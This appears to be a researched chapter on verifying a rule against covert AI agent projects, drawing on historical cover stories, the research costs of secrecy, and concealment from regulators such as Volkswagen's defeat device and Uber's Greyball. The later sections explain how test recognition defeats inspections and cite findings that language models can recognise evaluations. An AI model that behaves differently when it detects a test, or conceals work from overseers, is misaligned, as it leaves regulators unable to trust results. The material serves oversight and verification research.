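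Other features of the site fitted badly with its cover story. It had three separate areas spread over about 18 square kilometres. Its animal house had fine filters on the air going in and out, which would suit experiments with infectious diseases but not feeding yeast to chickens. The Federation of American Scientists page *Al Hakam / Al Hakum* reproduces UNSCOM's findings on this. When inspectors asked for the ventilation plan of another building, Iraq said that page had been lost. Iraq had also falsified a fermenter's import papers to show another site as its destination.

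The military industry commission, rather than the Ministry of Agriculture, ran the factory. The economics were also odd, because the largest planned fermenter would have made about 500 tonnes of feed a year, while the director estimated that Iraq needed at least 200,000 tonnes.

UNSCOM tested the pesticide in 1995 and found that almost all the samples lacked a gene the bacteria needed to kill insects. This was weaker evidence of deception than it first appeared because, as UNMOVIC later pointed out, an honest producer's bacteria could have lost the gene while growing.

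Al Hakam's cover survived four years of inspections. The first team to visit, in September 1991, already suspected that it was a weapons plant, but the United Nations (2003) later acknowledged that UNSCOM found no conclusive evidence in its early inspections of such sites. The inspectors also disagreed among themselves. The chronology CBW Events quotes a former official who described some of them as infuriated by an internal report on a 1994 inspection. The report had apparently concluded that Al Hakam could not be used to make weapons.

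Accounting for Iraq's purchases did more to undermine its cover story than inspecting the buildings did. In autumn 1994, UNSCOM tried to add up all the equipment and growth media (nutrients that feed bacteria) that Iraq had acquired. The British Iraq Inquiry reports that this strengthened the suspicion about Al Hakam. Iraq said it had imported the media for hospital diagnostic laboratories, but it had bought nearly 39 tonnes in 1988 alone. By Iraq's own figures, its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so that purchase would have lasted them almost two centuries.

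Iraq admitted having an offensive biological weapons programme on 1 July 1995 but denied having put the agents into weapons. On 7 August General Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Ten days later Iraq admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads, according to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995). The first admission came five weeks before the defection, which popular accounts often credit with exposing the programme. The inspectors' calculations probably contributed to that admission, though Iraq also wanted relief from sanctions and had offered to discuss the biological issue in return for progress towards it.

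### Iran's university and research bodies

Iraq had tried an academic cover before Al Hakam. In 1974 it founded a research institute that was officially under its higher education ministry but supervised by the security services, and it kept buying equipment in the institute's name after closing it. Iran's use of academic bodies is better known because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) investigated it for more than a decade.

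The main body in the Iranian case was the Physics Research Centre, founded in 1989 at the Lavisan-Shian site in Tehran. Iran said the centre studied defence against nuclear attacks and accidents. Its head was also a professor at Sharif University of Technology, and he sought vacuum pumps, magnets and other equipment through the university. Such equipment can be used to enrich uranium, but physics and engineering departments use it too, and Iran said it was for teaching and research.

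The explanation was less convincing for some other items the centre had sought, such as equipment for handling fluorine, which enrichment plants need in quantity. IAEA inspectors also found a few particles of highly enriched uranium on vacuum equipment at a university. Iran attributed these to contamination, and in 2008 the agency judged its account of the equipment not inconsistent with the evidence, meaning that the agency could neither confirm nor refute it.

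Lavisan-Shian attracted suspicion after an Iranian opposition group named the site in 2003 and satellite images the next year showed that Iran had demolished the buildings and removed soil. Iran said that it had returned the land to the city after a dispute. Inspectors found no evidence of nuclear material in their samples, but warned that the demolition had made it much harder to detect.

The purchases began around 1990, and the IAEA was asking about them by 2005, so the academic cover lasted roughly 15 years. It failed mainly because of documents, including more than 1,000 pages that a member state gave the agency in 2005 and a large archive that Israeli agents took from a warehouse in Tehran in 2018. According to information from member states in the agency's 2011 report, the programme's leader, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, later headed Malek Ashtar University of Technology, which belongs to the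 defence ministry.

In its final assessment in December 2015, the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a co-ordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear explosive device before the end of 2003. It found that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies, and it had no credible indications of such work after 2009. Iran denied having had a weapons programme and called some of the documents forgeries. The agency checked what it could against its own interviews, samples and trade data, but its case against the research bodies depended heavily on intelligence that outsiders could not examine.

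### Project Azorian

In 1968 a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles sank in the Pacific, in water about five kilometres deep. The CIA decided to raise it and needed a cover story for building a very large ship with a derrick and a huge opening in its hull. It chose deep-sea mining, and the reclusive billionaire Howard Hughes agreed to pose as the owner of a venture to collect manganese nodules, lumps of metal ore on the Pacific floor. The CIA released much of its own history of the operation in 2010.

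The mining cover story accounted for the ship, the miles of pipe and the weeks spent in one place in the open ocean. It also accounted for the secrecy, since a company with a new technology would hide it from competitors. Hughes owned his company outright, so there were no other shareholders who might ask about profits. Nobody had mined the deep sea commercially, so outsiders had little idea what a mining ship should look like.

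The giant claw that would grip the submarine was much harder to explain. Engineers built it inside a roofed barge, which they then submerged so that the ship could take the claw aboard from below, out of sight. The ship's position was also hard to explain, because it had to stop directly above the wreck. In the summer of 1974, two Soviet vessels watched it for about two weeks, and one came very close. They left before the crew had finished the lift. Most of the submarine broke away on the way up, and the CIA recovered only part of the bow.

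The cover lasted a little over four years, from late 1970 until February 1975. Burglars had broken into a Hughes office in June 1974, and a document about the project may have been among the papers they took. More people learned of the project through the police inquiry, and the *Los Angeles Times* published a garbled version of the story. The CIA's director persuaded other editors to wait, but the columnist Jack Anderson revealed the operation in March. The CIA then abandoned its plan for a second attempt. The cover still mostly succeeded because it was needed only until the ship had finished lifting, whereas a hidden laboratory needs cover for as long as it operates.

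### Why dual-use work makes the best cover

Dual-use equipment or knowledge has both permitted and forbidden applications. An inspector who gets inside a factory that makes only missiles has her proof, but if she finds a fermenter that can grow yeast or anthrax, she has to judge what its owner wants it for. The owner can truthfully answer most of her questions about the machines, staff and invoices, and needs to lie only about their purpose.

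The cover may be partly true. UNMOVIC thought that Iraq might have meant Al Hakam to make civilian products whenever it didn't need weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) describes a legal version of this, in which states that want the option of a nuclear weapon build the capability in a civilian programme and put off deciding whether to make one.

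Nuclear inspectors can reduce the problem of civilian cover by tracking uranium and plutonium. Both are rare and radioactive, and Baker notes that getting them in usable form is the hardest step towards a bomb. Biological inspectors have no similarly scarce material to track, since one vial of bacteria can grow into tonnes. AI is somewhere in between, because advanced chips are scarce enough to count but can be used for both permitted and banned work.

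A cover story usually explains the type of material an institution has better than the quantity. Hospitals use growth media, for example, but not 39 tonnes of it. Cover stories are also weak at explaining who is paying and whether anybody wants the product. An inspector can check quantities, funding and demand without having to judge anyone's intentions.

Judging purpose can also lead to false accusations. In 1972, after President Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme, a Soviet delegation visited its former laboratories, which were about to become cancer research centres. The visitors complained that the tour was superficial. Zilinskas describes a lasting Soviet belief that the weapons work had moved to universities and private companies. The Soviet Union was itself doing something close to this, and American double agents had encouraged the suspicion.

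In Iraq, the most damaging example, one real cover later made innocent dual-use sites look suspicious. In 2002 the British government's dossier on Iraqi weapons listed a vaccine institute and a veterinary vaccine plant among its sites of concern, partly because of Iraq's earlier deception. After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group confirmed from several sources that pesticide production at Al Hakam, a biological weapons plant, had been a cover in the 1990s, but it found no stockpiles and no revived production.

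### Universities, hospitals and cloud firms

No covert AI agent project has been confirmed, so the closest evidence is about armed forces that obtain AI through civilian suppliers. Most of it concerns China, because American export controls give investigators a reason to look there.

The Chinese military publishes many of its requests to suppliers. McFaul and Bresnick analysed thousands of these notices for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. In May 2025 a military laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips to model electromagnetic and infrared signatures with commercial language models. The United States bars the export of these chips to China. In a July 2024 notice, the military sought 10 million core-hours of supercomputing from a supplier that could provide restricted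 American chips. In another, it asked for a cyber training range that was compatible with models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and capable of "intelligent penetration".

These notices are good evidence of what military units want, and some request systems that come close to agents, such as the cyber range. But they are only requests, and McFaul and Bresnick say they can't tell how much American hardware the military uses. The buyers also weren't hiding, at least from Chinese suppliers. Under a tool-only rule, a government that meant to cheat would presumably stop publishing such notices, and analysts would lose their best source.

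American court records contain a clearer case of disguise. The National University of Defense Technology belongs to the Chinese military, and the US Commerce Department restricted sales to it in 2015 because of its supercomputers. In July 2025 the software company Cadence agreed to plead guilty to selling chip-design tools to the university, which had used the civilian-sounding name Central South CAD Center. According to the plea, staff at Cadence's Chinese subsidiary knew who the customer was and kept it from colleagues who checked compliance. The name and the silence of a few employees were enough to hide the customer's identity for years.

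Blacklisting is weaker evidence than a guilty plea because the Commerce Department needs only reasonable cause to believe that a firm threatens American security or foreign policy interests. In January 2025 the department blacklisted Zhipu, an AI company that grew out of Tsinghua University, for helping to modernise China's military. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. An unnamed American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was willingly supporting Chinese military and intelligence operations, but published no evidence. DeepSeek's models do appear in military notices, but anyone can download the models, so that alone doesn't show that the company helped the military.

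Universities and hospitals are harder still to classify. Reuters found in 2024 that Shenzhen University had paid an intermediary for access to restricted Nvidia chips on Amazon's cloud. This was legal at the time, and there was no evidence that the project was military. A military hospital in Wuhan announced in 2025 that it had installed a DeepSeek model, but the use it described, helping its doctors, is ordinary medicine.

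Cloud companies also have limited knowledge of how customers use their servers. In August 2025 journalists reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft examined its own business records, found support for parts of the report and cut off some services. It did not look at the customer's data, because its privacy commitments forbade this. A cloud company under a tool-only rule would face the same obstacle if a customer described its agentic training as medical research.

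Most institutions with military ties do ordinary research. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute estimated in 2019 that even at the seven Chinese universities closest to the defence industry, only just under 30% of employed graduates went to work in that sector. Military ties are also normal in other countries. Johns Hopkins University runs a large laboratory for the US armed forces, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to four American AI companies. A verifier who treated every such tie as a sign of a covert project would flag much of the world's AI research and discourage honest scientists from co-operating with her.

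Institutions that do real research make the best cover, so a verifier can't exempt them. She can at least compare the computing power they have with what their stated work requires. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital has 64 AI chips and says it uses them to read 1,000 scans a day. If each scan takes one chip 10 seconds, the work needs less than 3 chip-hours a day, and the hospital has 1,536. The hospital could reply that it is also training new medical models, which can use almost any amount of computing. This is a more plausible explanation than Iraq had for its growth media. The verifier could then ask to see those models and talk to the doctors who are supposed to use them. Talking to users could also have helped at Al Hakam, where Iraqi farmers could have told inspectors that they didn't much like the pesticide.

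## What secrecy has cost research programmes

Inside a programme, managers usually protect secrets through compartmentalization, dividing the work so that each person knows only the part they need. This limits what any one person can give away, but it slows research because people in separate compartments duplicate work, miss each other's errors and can't easily pass on unwritten skills. Secrecy also makes hiring harder, because managers need people they trust and may have to investigate them first.

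In the inspection game described earlier, hiding the work reduced a violator's payoff by 0.4. That number was invented, and nobody has measured the real one for an AI project. In older programmes, estimates of secrecy's effect range from nothing detectable to a ninefold loss of speed.

### Compartments in the Manhattan Project

General Leslie Groves, who ran the American atomic bomb project in the Second World War, regarded compartmentalization as the heart of security. Many of his scientists hated it. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that it had delayed the bomb by about eighteen months, because nobody had combined facts held in different compartments. Nobody can test that figure, and Szilard had been quarrelling with Groves for years. Groves reluctantly tolerated a partial exception at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, where the director, Robert Oppenheimer,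 held a regular meeting for scientists from the whole laboratory to discuss each other's problems.

The barriers between sites remained. In *Los Alamos From Below*, a 1975 talk, the physicist Richard Feynman described their effect on the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which was separating the explosive form of uranium. Los Alamos sent instructions for measuring how much of it a sample contained, but the Oak Ridge staff never got the measurements right. The physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on going to see what they were doing, although Army policy was to keep Los Alamos's knowledge at Los Alamos. He found workers wheeling a large bottle of uranium solution through the plant, and they told him they would handle the purified uranium the same way.

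The Army knew how much uranium a bomb needed and thought the plant would never hold that much. It didn't know that water slows neutrons, which lets a far smaller amount in solution start a lethal chain reaction. Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain. A colonel wanted him to give the staff safety rules without the physics behind them. Feynman replied that they couldn't follow rules they didn't understand, and the colonel agreed. The staff then formed groups to do their own calculations and began to redesign the plant.

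Feynman also described how secrecy slowed work at Los Alamos. A group of young Army technicians there used IBM punched-card machines to calculate how much energy a bomb would release. Nobody had told them what the numbers meant, and they finished three problems in nine months. Feynman took over the group, and Oppenheimer got permission for him to explain what the calculations were for. The technicians began to work at night without supervision and to invent better methods. They finished nine problems in the next three months, nine times the earlier rate.

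The lecture can't account for the whole gain. The previous supervisor had stopped supervising because he was absorbed in making a machine print tables of arctangents, and the group also learned to run two or three problems at once, on cards of different colours. The size of the gain is uncertain too. Elsewhere in the talk, a colleague credits the group with nearly two problems a month, about six times the old rate. Patty Templeton, writing for the laboratory's research centre, says the time for each calculation fell from three months to less than three weeks, a gain of more than four times. Telling the technicians probably helped a great deal, since they devised some of the new methods themselves, but a ninefold gain is closer to an upper limit than an estimate.

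### Biological weapons and unwritten skills

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, interviewed former weapons scientists in the United States, Russia and Kazakhstan for a book published in 2014. *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a reader's collection of extracts from it, includes her figures on five programmes:

| Programme | Length | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
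| Soviet Union | 60 years | $35 billion | Bombs filled with several traditional agents; work on engineered germs stayed exploratory |
| United States | 27 years | $700 million | A small arsenal of bombs with half a dozen agents, and no missiles to carry them |
| Iraq | 20 years | Over $80 million in the last five years | Bombs that would have destroyed most of the agent inside them |
| South Africa | 12 years | Over $30 million | Poisons for assassination only |
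| Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult | 6 years | About $10 million | Failure at every stage |

Her explanation is that these programmes lacked tacit knowledge, the skills people learn by working beside someone who already has them. Living organisms behave unpredictably, and written instructions leave out many of the small adjustments that make an experiment work. Secrecy makes these skills harder to pass on. Soviet authorities, for example, chose not to link the parts of their programme directly, so that each person would know little about the whole. This caused repeated failures when germs had to move from the laboratory to the factory. According to Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016, *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*), Aum lost some of its skills when it moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security reasons.

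Errors also go uncorrected when people are afraid to report them. In the Soviet and Iraqi programmes and in Aum, leaders punished failure harshly, and staff faked results to please them. Secrecy kept away most outsiders, who might have noticed the faked results.

Ouagrham-Gormley's 2012 article *Barriers to Bioweapons* argues that covert programmes suffer more than others because secrecy further restricts the spread of knowledge. The five cases are consistent with this, but they don't isolate the effect of secrecy. The American programme broke no treaty but also achieved little, with about a dozen agencies disagreeing about its goals. Drug companies also often fail when they move to large-scale production. In Iraq and the Soviet Union, dictatorship may have done as much harm as secrecy.

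Secrecy did not stop the Soviet Union from making familiar weapons. Eden and colleagues cite a report that it produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria. The programme did much worse at creating new germs, which suggests that secrecy does the most harm when researchers have to discover something. If so, it would do less harm to a covert AI project that followed a published recipe than to one that needed new ideas. An AI project would also be easier to move than a germ weapons programme, because a copied program runs as it did before, while bacteria may grow differently after a move.

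### Secret patents

The best statistical evidence comes from American patents. From July 1940 the US Patent Office could order applicants to keep an invention secret. Anyone who disobeyed could lose the patent rights and, from 1941, also risked a $10,000 fine and up to two years in prison. The Patent Office issued about 11,200 such orders during the war, covering roughly one application in 25, and lifted nearly all of them in November 1945. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) used archival records to identify 8,475 of these applications, of which 6,353 had become patents by 1979. He compared these patents with others of the same technical class and year. As a further check, he examined 13,131 patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open. He excluded the Manhattan Project's patents, which mostly stayed secret after the war.

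Gross estimated that a firm with all its wartime applications in a field under secrecy orders was 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in 1946–50 than a firm with almost none. In 1956–60 the gap was still about 25 points. Among firms and inventors with fewer than 20 patents before the war, the gap in 1946–50 was 67 points. Gross thinks these firms cut back on research, because a change in patenting habits alone should have shown up more strongly in large firms, but they may have kept inventing and just stopped applying for patents.

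He also measured how much other inventors built on the secret work. An invention from 1940 could stay secret for five years, and one from 1945 for only a few months. Among organisations without wartime research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited by a later patent than those filed in 1940, after allowing for differences between classes and years. Most of the difference came from citing patents filed three or four years later, after which it faded. Inventors seem to have lost a few years of follow-up work and then caught up.

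Firms that held contracts from the government's wartime research agency showed no detectable loss on either measure. They had a customer for their secret inventions, and they could ask permission to share them with military suppliers. A covert AI project with a rich sponsor would resemble these contractors more than a small firm with an invention it couldn't sell. But the estimates for contractors are imprecise, and the data are also consistent with a drop of about 20 points in their patenting.

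Gross's results mostly concern firms that lost a market and outsiders who couldn't see an invention, so they are weak evidence of how fast people work inside a secret programme. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, a 2018 study by Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger, has the same limit. It examines how the First World War cut scientists off from research in enemy countries. Scientists who had relied on the newest foreign work published fewer papers in leading journals afterwards than those who had relied on work from home. A covert AI project could still read everything that others published, but it would lose their criticism of its own work, which neither study measures.

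### Secret programmes that were fast

Some secret programmes have been very quick. The Manhattan Project tested a bomb in July 1945, less than three years after Groves took charge. In 1943 Lockheed built a prototype of the XP-80 jet fighter in 143 days with about two dozen engineers. Its U-2 spy plane first flew in August 1955, about eight months after President Eisenhower approved it.

These projects had money and high priority, and they put their key people in one place and let them talk to each other. When Feynman arrived at Los Alamos, Robert Serber explained to the theorists everything the project knew about the bomb. Hans Bethe, the head of theory, came to Feynman's office to test his ideas on someone who would argue. Before that, Feynman had toured the project's groups in Chicago to learn about their problems. By his account, his suggestion let one group solve in half an hour a problem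 it had worked on for three months.

Free discussion within Los Alamos helped spies as well as physicists. Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, both physicists there, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, which copied it for its first nuclear test. In all, Soviet spies obtained about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project. Applying Groves's compartmentalization within Los Alamos might have kept some of this from Fuchs, but it would also have kept it from the people designing the bomb.

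The fast programmes also had advantages that a violator might lack. Their governments protected them with guards, censors and criminal law, and no inspector had a right to enter. A state that hid an agent project from a treaty body could offer the same protection. A company hiding one from its regulator could sue an employee who talked but couldn't imprison them, and the lawsuit might draw more attention to the project.

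### The number of people an AI project would have to tell

AI companies already restrict some projects internally. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that while OpenAI was developing its o1 reasoning model, only staff admitted to the project could discuss it in shared offices. The secrecy was partial, since Reuters wrote about the work, then known as Q*, in November 2023, about ten months before OpenAI released the first version. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the restrictions slowed it down.

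Author lists give a rough idea of how many people such work takes, though they often include people who helped only a little and leave out those who run the data centre. Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models lists more than 500 people, and the report on DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model released in December 2024, lists about 200. A covert agent project might start from a model its developer already held lawfully, in which case DeepSeek-R1 is a better comparison. DeepSeek made it by further training V3 with reinforcement learning, and its paper lists 18 core contributors and well over a hundred others. An OpenAI researcher said on a company podcast in April 2025 that five to ten people could now retrain GPT-4, a model released two years earlier. That claim was untested, and those people would be using tools that hundreds of colleagues had built.

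Judging from these few cases, a project that started with an existing model might need ten to two hundred people working on it directly. Iraq's biological weapons programme had about a hundred. Not all of the project's staff would have to know its real purpose, but keeping it from some of them may slow the work. The table shows how much more slowly a project with 200 staff would run if only 40 of them knew the purpose than if all of them did.

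| Speed of an uninformed person, compared with an informed one | Output of the whole project | Times slower |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 70% | 76% | 1.3 |
| 11% (Feynman's ninefold gap) | 29% | 3.5 |

In the last row, the 160 uninformed people contribute only as much as 18 informed ones, and the managers might do better to send them away. An AI project would probably be nearer the middle row, because engineers who believe they are improving a coding assistant still understand the code, the training tasks and the scores, whereas Feynman's technicians were punching numbers that meant nothing to them. The engineers would lose more time if the hidden agent did a very different job, such as breaking into computer networks, because nothing they had been told would help them design tasks for it.

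A government that wanted full secrecy would also have to recruit and vet its staff. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) considers this problem for a hypothetical US AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak. An ordinary US government background check can take months or years. By one measure, nearly half of the world's top AI researchers come from China, and many of them might never pass. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, predicted that top engineers would rather join a startup than live in rural North Dakota. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND Corporation study of AI security, answered that the strictest rules would apply only to small groups, since most laboratory work doesn't require direct access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. But he was discussing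 protection against theft. Hiding a project's purpose could require restrictions on more people, because staff who never touch the weights may still work out what they are for.

AI agents that do research could reduce these numbers. The main evidence is what the companies say about themselves:

- Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models had written more than 80% of the code it merged in May.
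- In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. It used its own models to make the ratings.
- OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had a system able to do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. According to Help Net Security, people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

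In an independent test reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents questions from unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

So far, agents seem to replace programming more than judgement about what to try and whether a result is sound. A covert project could already keep many of its programmers uninformed, so replacing them would cut its staff by more than it cut the number of people who know the secret. The larger effect might be on speed. The 40 informed people in the example could give agents the full purpose of the work, which they couldn't safely give to their 160 uninformed colleagues, and so avoid most of the loss in the table. But the agents would leave records of their work on the company's computers, which anyone with access could read.

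A tool-only rule would forbid the agents unless it let existing ones keep running. A violator without any would need people to build the first ones, and would bear the full burden of secrecy until those agents worked.

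## Projects hidden from boards, safety staff and regulators

A company that hides a project from a regulator usually has to hide it from some of its own people too, because a director or safety researcher might stop it or report it. Managers may simply stay silent about the project, or they may describe it misleadingly, for instance as routine maintenance. They may also use active deception, arranging what overseers see so that the overseers' own checks give a wrong answer. Silence is often lawful, while lying to a regulator usually isn't. Most of the evidence about AI companies concerns silence. The best-documented case of active deception by a company comes from the car industry.

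### Volkswagen's defeat device

In 2006 Volkswagen was designing a diesel engine for the American market, where a much stricter limit on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful exhaust gases, would take full effect with the 2007 models. In the statement of facts attached to its 2017 plea agreement with the US Justice Department, Volkswagen admitted that the managers of engine development realised they couldn't meet the limit with a car that enough Americans would want to buy. Its engineers instead adapted software from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, that could detect when a regulator was testing the car.

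Regulators made this possible by always running the same tests. The car stood on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays still, and a driver followed a published pattern of speeds, which the software recognised. During a test it ran the emissions controls properly, and on the road it cut them back so far that the car sometimes emitted 35 times the legal limit. Such software is called a defeat device in American law.

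Audi built its own version for larger engines, which cleaned their exhaust with a urea solution. Using enough of it on the road would have required either more frequent refills or a bigger tank, which would have meant a smaller boot. Cheating let Audi avoid these drawbacks, which customers would have noticed.

Volkswagen also had to maintain the deception. In 2012 parts began to fail in customers' cars, and engineers suspected that the software was leaving some cars in test mode on ordinary roads, which strained the exhaust system. They changed the software so that cars started in road mode and switched to test mode only when it recognised a test. They also made it check whether the steering wheel was being turned, since nobody steers during a dynamometer test. Volkswagen installed the change in cars it had already sold and told regulators and customers that the update would improve the cars.

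### Who knew

Engineers objected several times. In May 2006, one warned colleagues by email that the Audi software was pure cheating on the test cycle and that they absolutely could not use it in the American project. That autumn, others took their objections to the head of engine development for the Volkswagen brand, who told them to continue and not to get caught. Another argument in October 2007 ended the same way. In 2012, engineers used a document to explain the software to two senior managers, who both told them to destroy the document.

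The statement of facts records no employee telling a regulator about the plan before August 2015. The objectors went to their superiors, who had already approved it or wanted it to stay hidden. An internal complaint could have worked only if it reached someone with no stake in the project.

Nobody has settled how far up the company the knowledge went. All the managers in the plea agreement ranked below the management board. Martin Winterkorn, then chief executive, denies any part in the decision and says he learned of the software only shortly before the American authorities exposed it, according to iDNES.cz's *V Mnichově začal další soud ohledně emisního skandálu dieselgate*. Prosecutors contend that he knew the details by May 2014, according to Trend's *Manažéri Volkswagenu sú vinní, súd v kauze Dieselgate rozhodol*. The court has suspended his case because of his health.

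A German court convicted four other former managers in May 2025, and those verdicts are under appeal. The judge said that three men had taken the key decision at a meeting in 2006 and that many others at Volkswagen had taken part, according to Matussek's *Four ex-VW managers convicted in Germany over diesel scandal*. Another trial, of six former managers and employees, opened more than eleven years after the scandal was exposed and has hearings scheduled until December 2028, according to dpa-AFX's *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess*. If courts with seized documents and sworn witnesses need more than a decade to establish who knew, a regulator can't learn much by asking directors whether they know of any hidden projects.

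### The road measurements and the admission

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tests only a few dozen vehicles a year, and its checks on cars already in use had found nothing wrong. The discovery came from outside the agency, after the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, saw reports that some European diesels passed their tests but polluted far more on the road. The ICCT hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars in the United States.

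Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted portable instruments to three cars and drove them on five routes in California, covering motorways, cities and hills (*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014). They also had two of the cars tested at the California regulator's laboratory. Slides from the university's emissions centre, CAFEE (2019), identify the cars and give the contract's value as about $69,000.

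| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road | In the regulator's laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit | Less than half the limit |
| BMW X5 | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on hilly rural roads | Not tested |

The road results alone were ambiguous. The BMW also exceeded the limit on hills, and US regulators did not accuse BMW of cheating with that model. The Passat averaged six times the limit on a drive of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, but stayed below it when cruising on flat motorway. Thompson and colleagues warned against drawing general conclusions from three cars. But the contrast between the same car's clean result in the laboratory and its bad results on nearly every road needed an explanation.

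Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014. Managers decided to appear co-operative while hiding the cause, and for more than a year their staff gave regulators false explanations, such as driving patterns and technical faults. The California regulator ran more tests and asked increasingly specific questions. Both the California regulator and the EPA also threatened not to certify the 2016 models, which Volkswagen could not sell without their approval. This threat probably mattered as much as the data, because Volkswagen would lose sales if it kept hiding the cause.

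On 18 August 2015 Volkswagen managers approved a script for the next meeting that continued the concealment. The following day an employee ignored it and told California officials that some cars treated their emissions differently on a dynamometer. The company formally admitted the defeat device on 3 September. Meanwhile, employees destroyed documents they expected to be legally ordered to preserve.

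Even then the company admitted only part of the fraud. On 2 November it denied putting forbidden software in its larger engines. Later that month Audi admitted that those engines contained a defeat device, and it made further admissions in 2016. The deception had lasted about nine and a half years and covered about 585,000 cars in the United States. Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties, and according to Matussek the affair has cost it more than €33 billion in all.

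### Greyball

Uber, the ride-hailing company, also built software that recognised its inspectors. In 2014 it was starting to operate in cities that hadn't authorised it, and officials there ordered rides to catch its drivers. A tool called Greyball marked the accounts of people Uber took to be officials and showed them a false version of the app, with imaginary cars or none. Uber identified them partly by checking whether they were near government offices or used payment cards linked to official bodies.

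Uber began using Greyball in Portland, Oregon, in December 2014 and stopped after the city approved its service the following April, according to Fortune (2017). *Greyball Audit Report* (Treat, 2017) acknowledges that the city discovered this only when *The New York Times* revealed the tool in March 2017. The newspaper had learned of Greyball from current and former employees, and it reported that at least 50 people inside Uber knew about the tool and that some had doubts about it. Uber first defended Greyball as protection against users who broke its terms, including those who worked with officials on stings, and then said it would stop using it against regulators. Portland did not fine Uber.

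Uber's Greyball tool was easier to expose than Volkswagen's emissions cheating, although Volkswagen had more to lose. An official who couldn't get a ride could have compared his screen with that of an ordinary customer beside him.

### Tests the subject can recognise

A passed test is evidence about ordinary behaviour only if the subject would have behaved the same way without the test. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues analysed the software of cars with defeat devices and blamed two features of emissions testing. The tests were standardised, so manufacturers knew exactly what their software had to recognise, and they measured the exhaust without examining the code.

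Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test reveals a banned ability 90% of the time when the subject doesn't recognise it, and that the subject recognises 95% of tests. The chance of detection falls to 0.9 × 0.05, or 4.5%. In the inspection game described earlier, deterring the developer required a 10% chance of catching him, so a verifier who relied on this test would fail to deter him even if she tested every time. Repeating the test would add little, as with repeated inspections.

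In April 2025 Meta submitted a special version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to LMArena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. This version was tuned for conversation and was not the one the public could download. Meta's announcement called it experimental, but LMArena said the company should have made the difference clearer. This is closer to a misleading statement than to a defeat device, and only a leaderboard ranking was at stake.

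A model may also recognise a test without any instruction from its developer. For the 2025 study *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model scored 0.83 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1, against 0.92 for the human comparison group. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a verifier could get a false result even from an honest company.

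One remedy is to vary the conditions and look for unexplained changes in behaviour. ICCT's *VW defeat devices* describes a seven-step method for doing this with cars, which doesn't require access to the code. For AI, a verifier could disguise her tests as ordinary work or examine records of real use. But she may not be able to get hold of the agent as easily as the West Virginia engineers could get hold of a Volkswagen, because if a company never releases its agent, only the company has a copy to test.

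### ChatGPT and OpenAI's board

A company's directors may not know even about a product it is about to release. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and learned of it on Twitter. She also made the more serious claim that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

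OpenAI rejected her account of Altman. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after she left, replied in *The Economist* that ChatGPT had begun as a research project on a model that had been available for more than eight months. They also cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not led the old board to dismiss Altman in November 2023.

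This reply, that the launch was too minor to need the board's attention, doesn't contradict the claim about Twitter. The view was defensible before the launch, but ChatGPT had a million users within five days. A rule that requires managers to tell the board about important projects would therefore leave a lot to the managers' judgement. It would be safer to give directors a complete list of large training runs and let them decide which are important.

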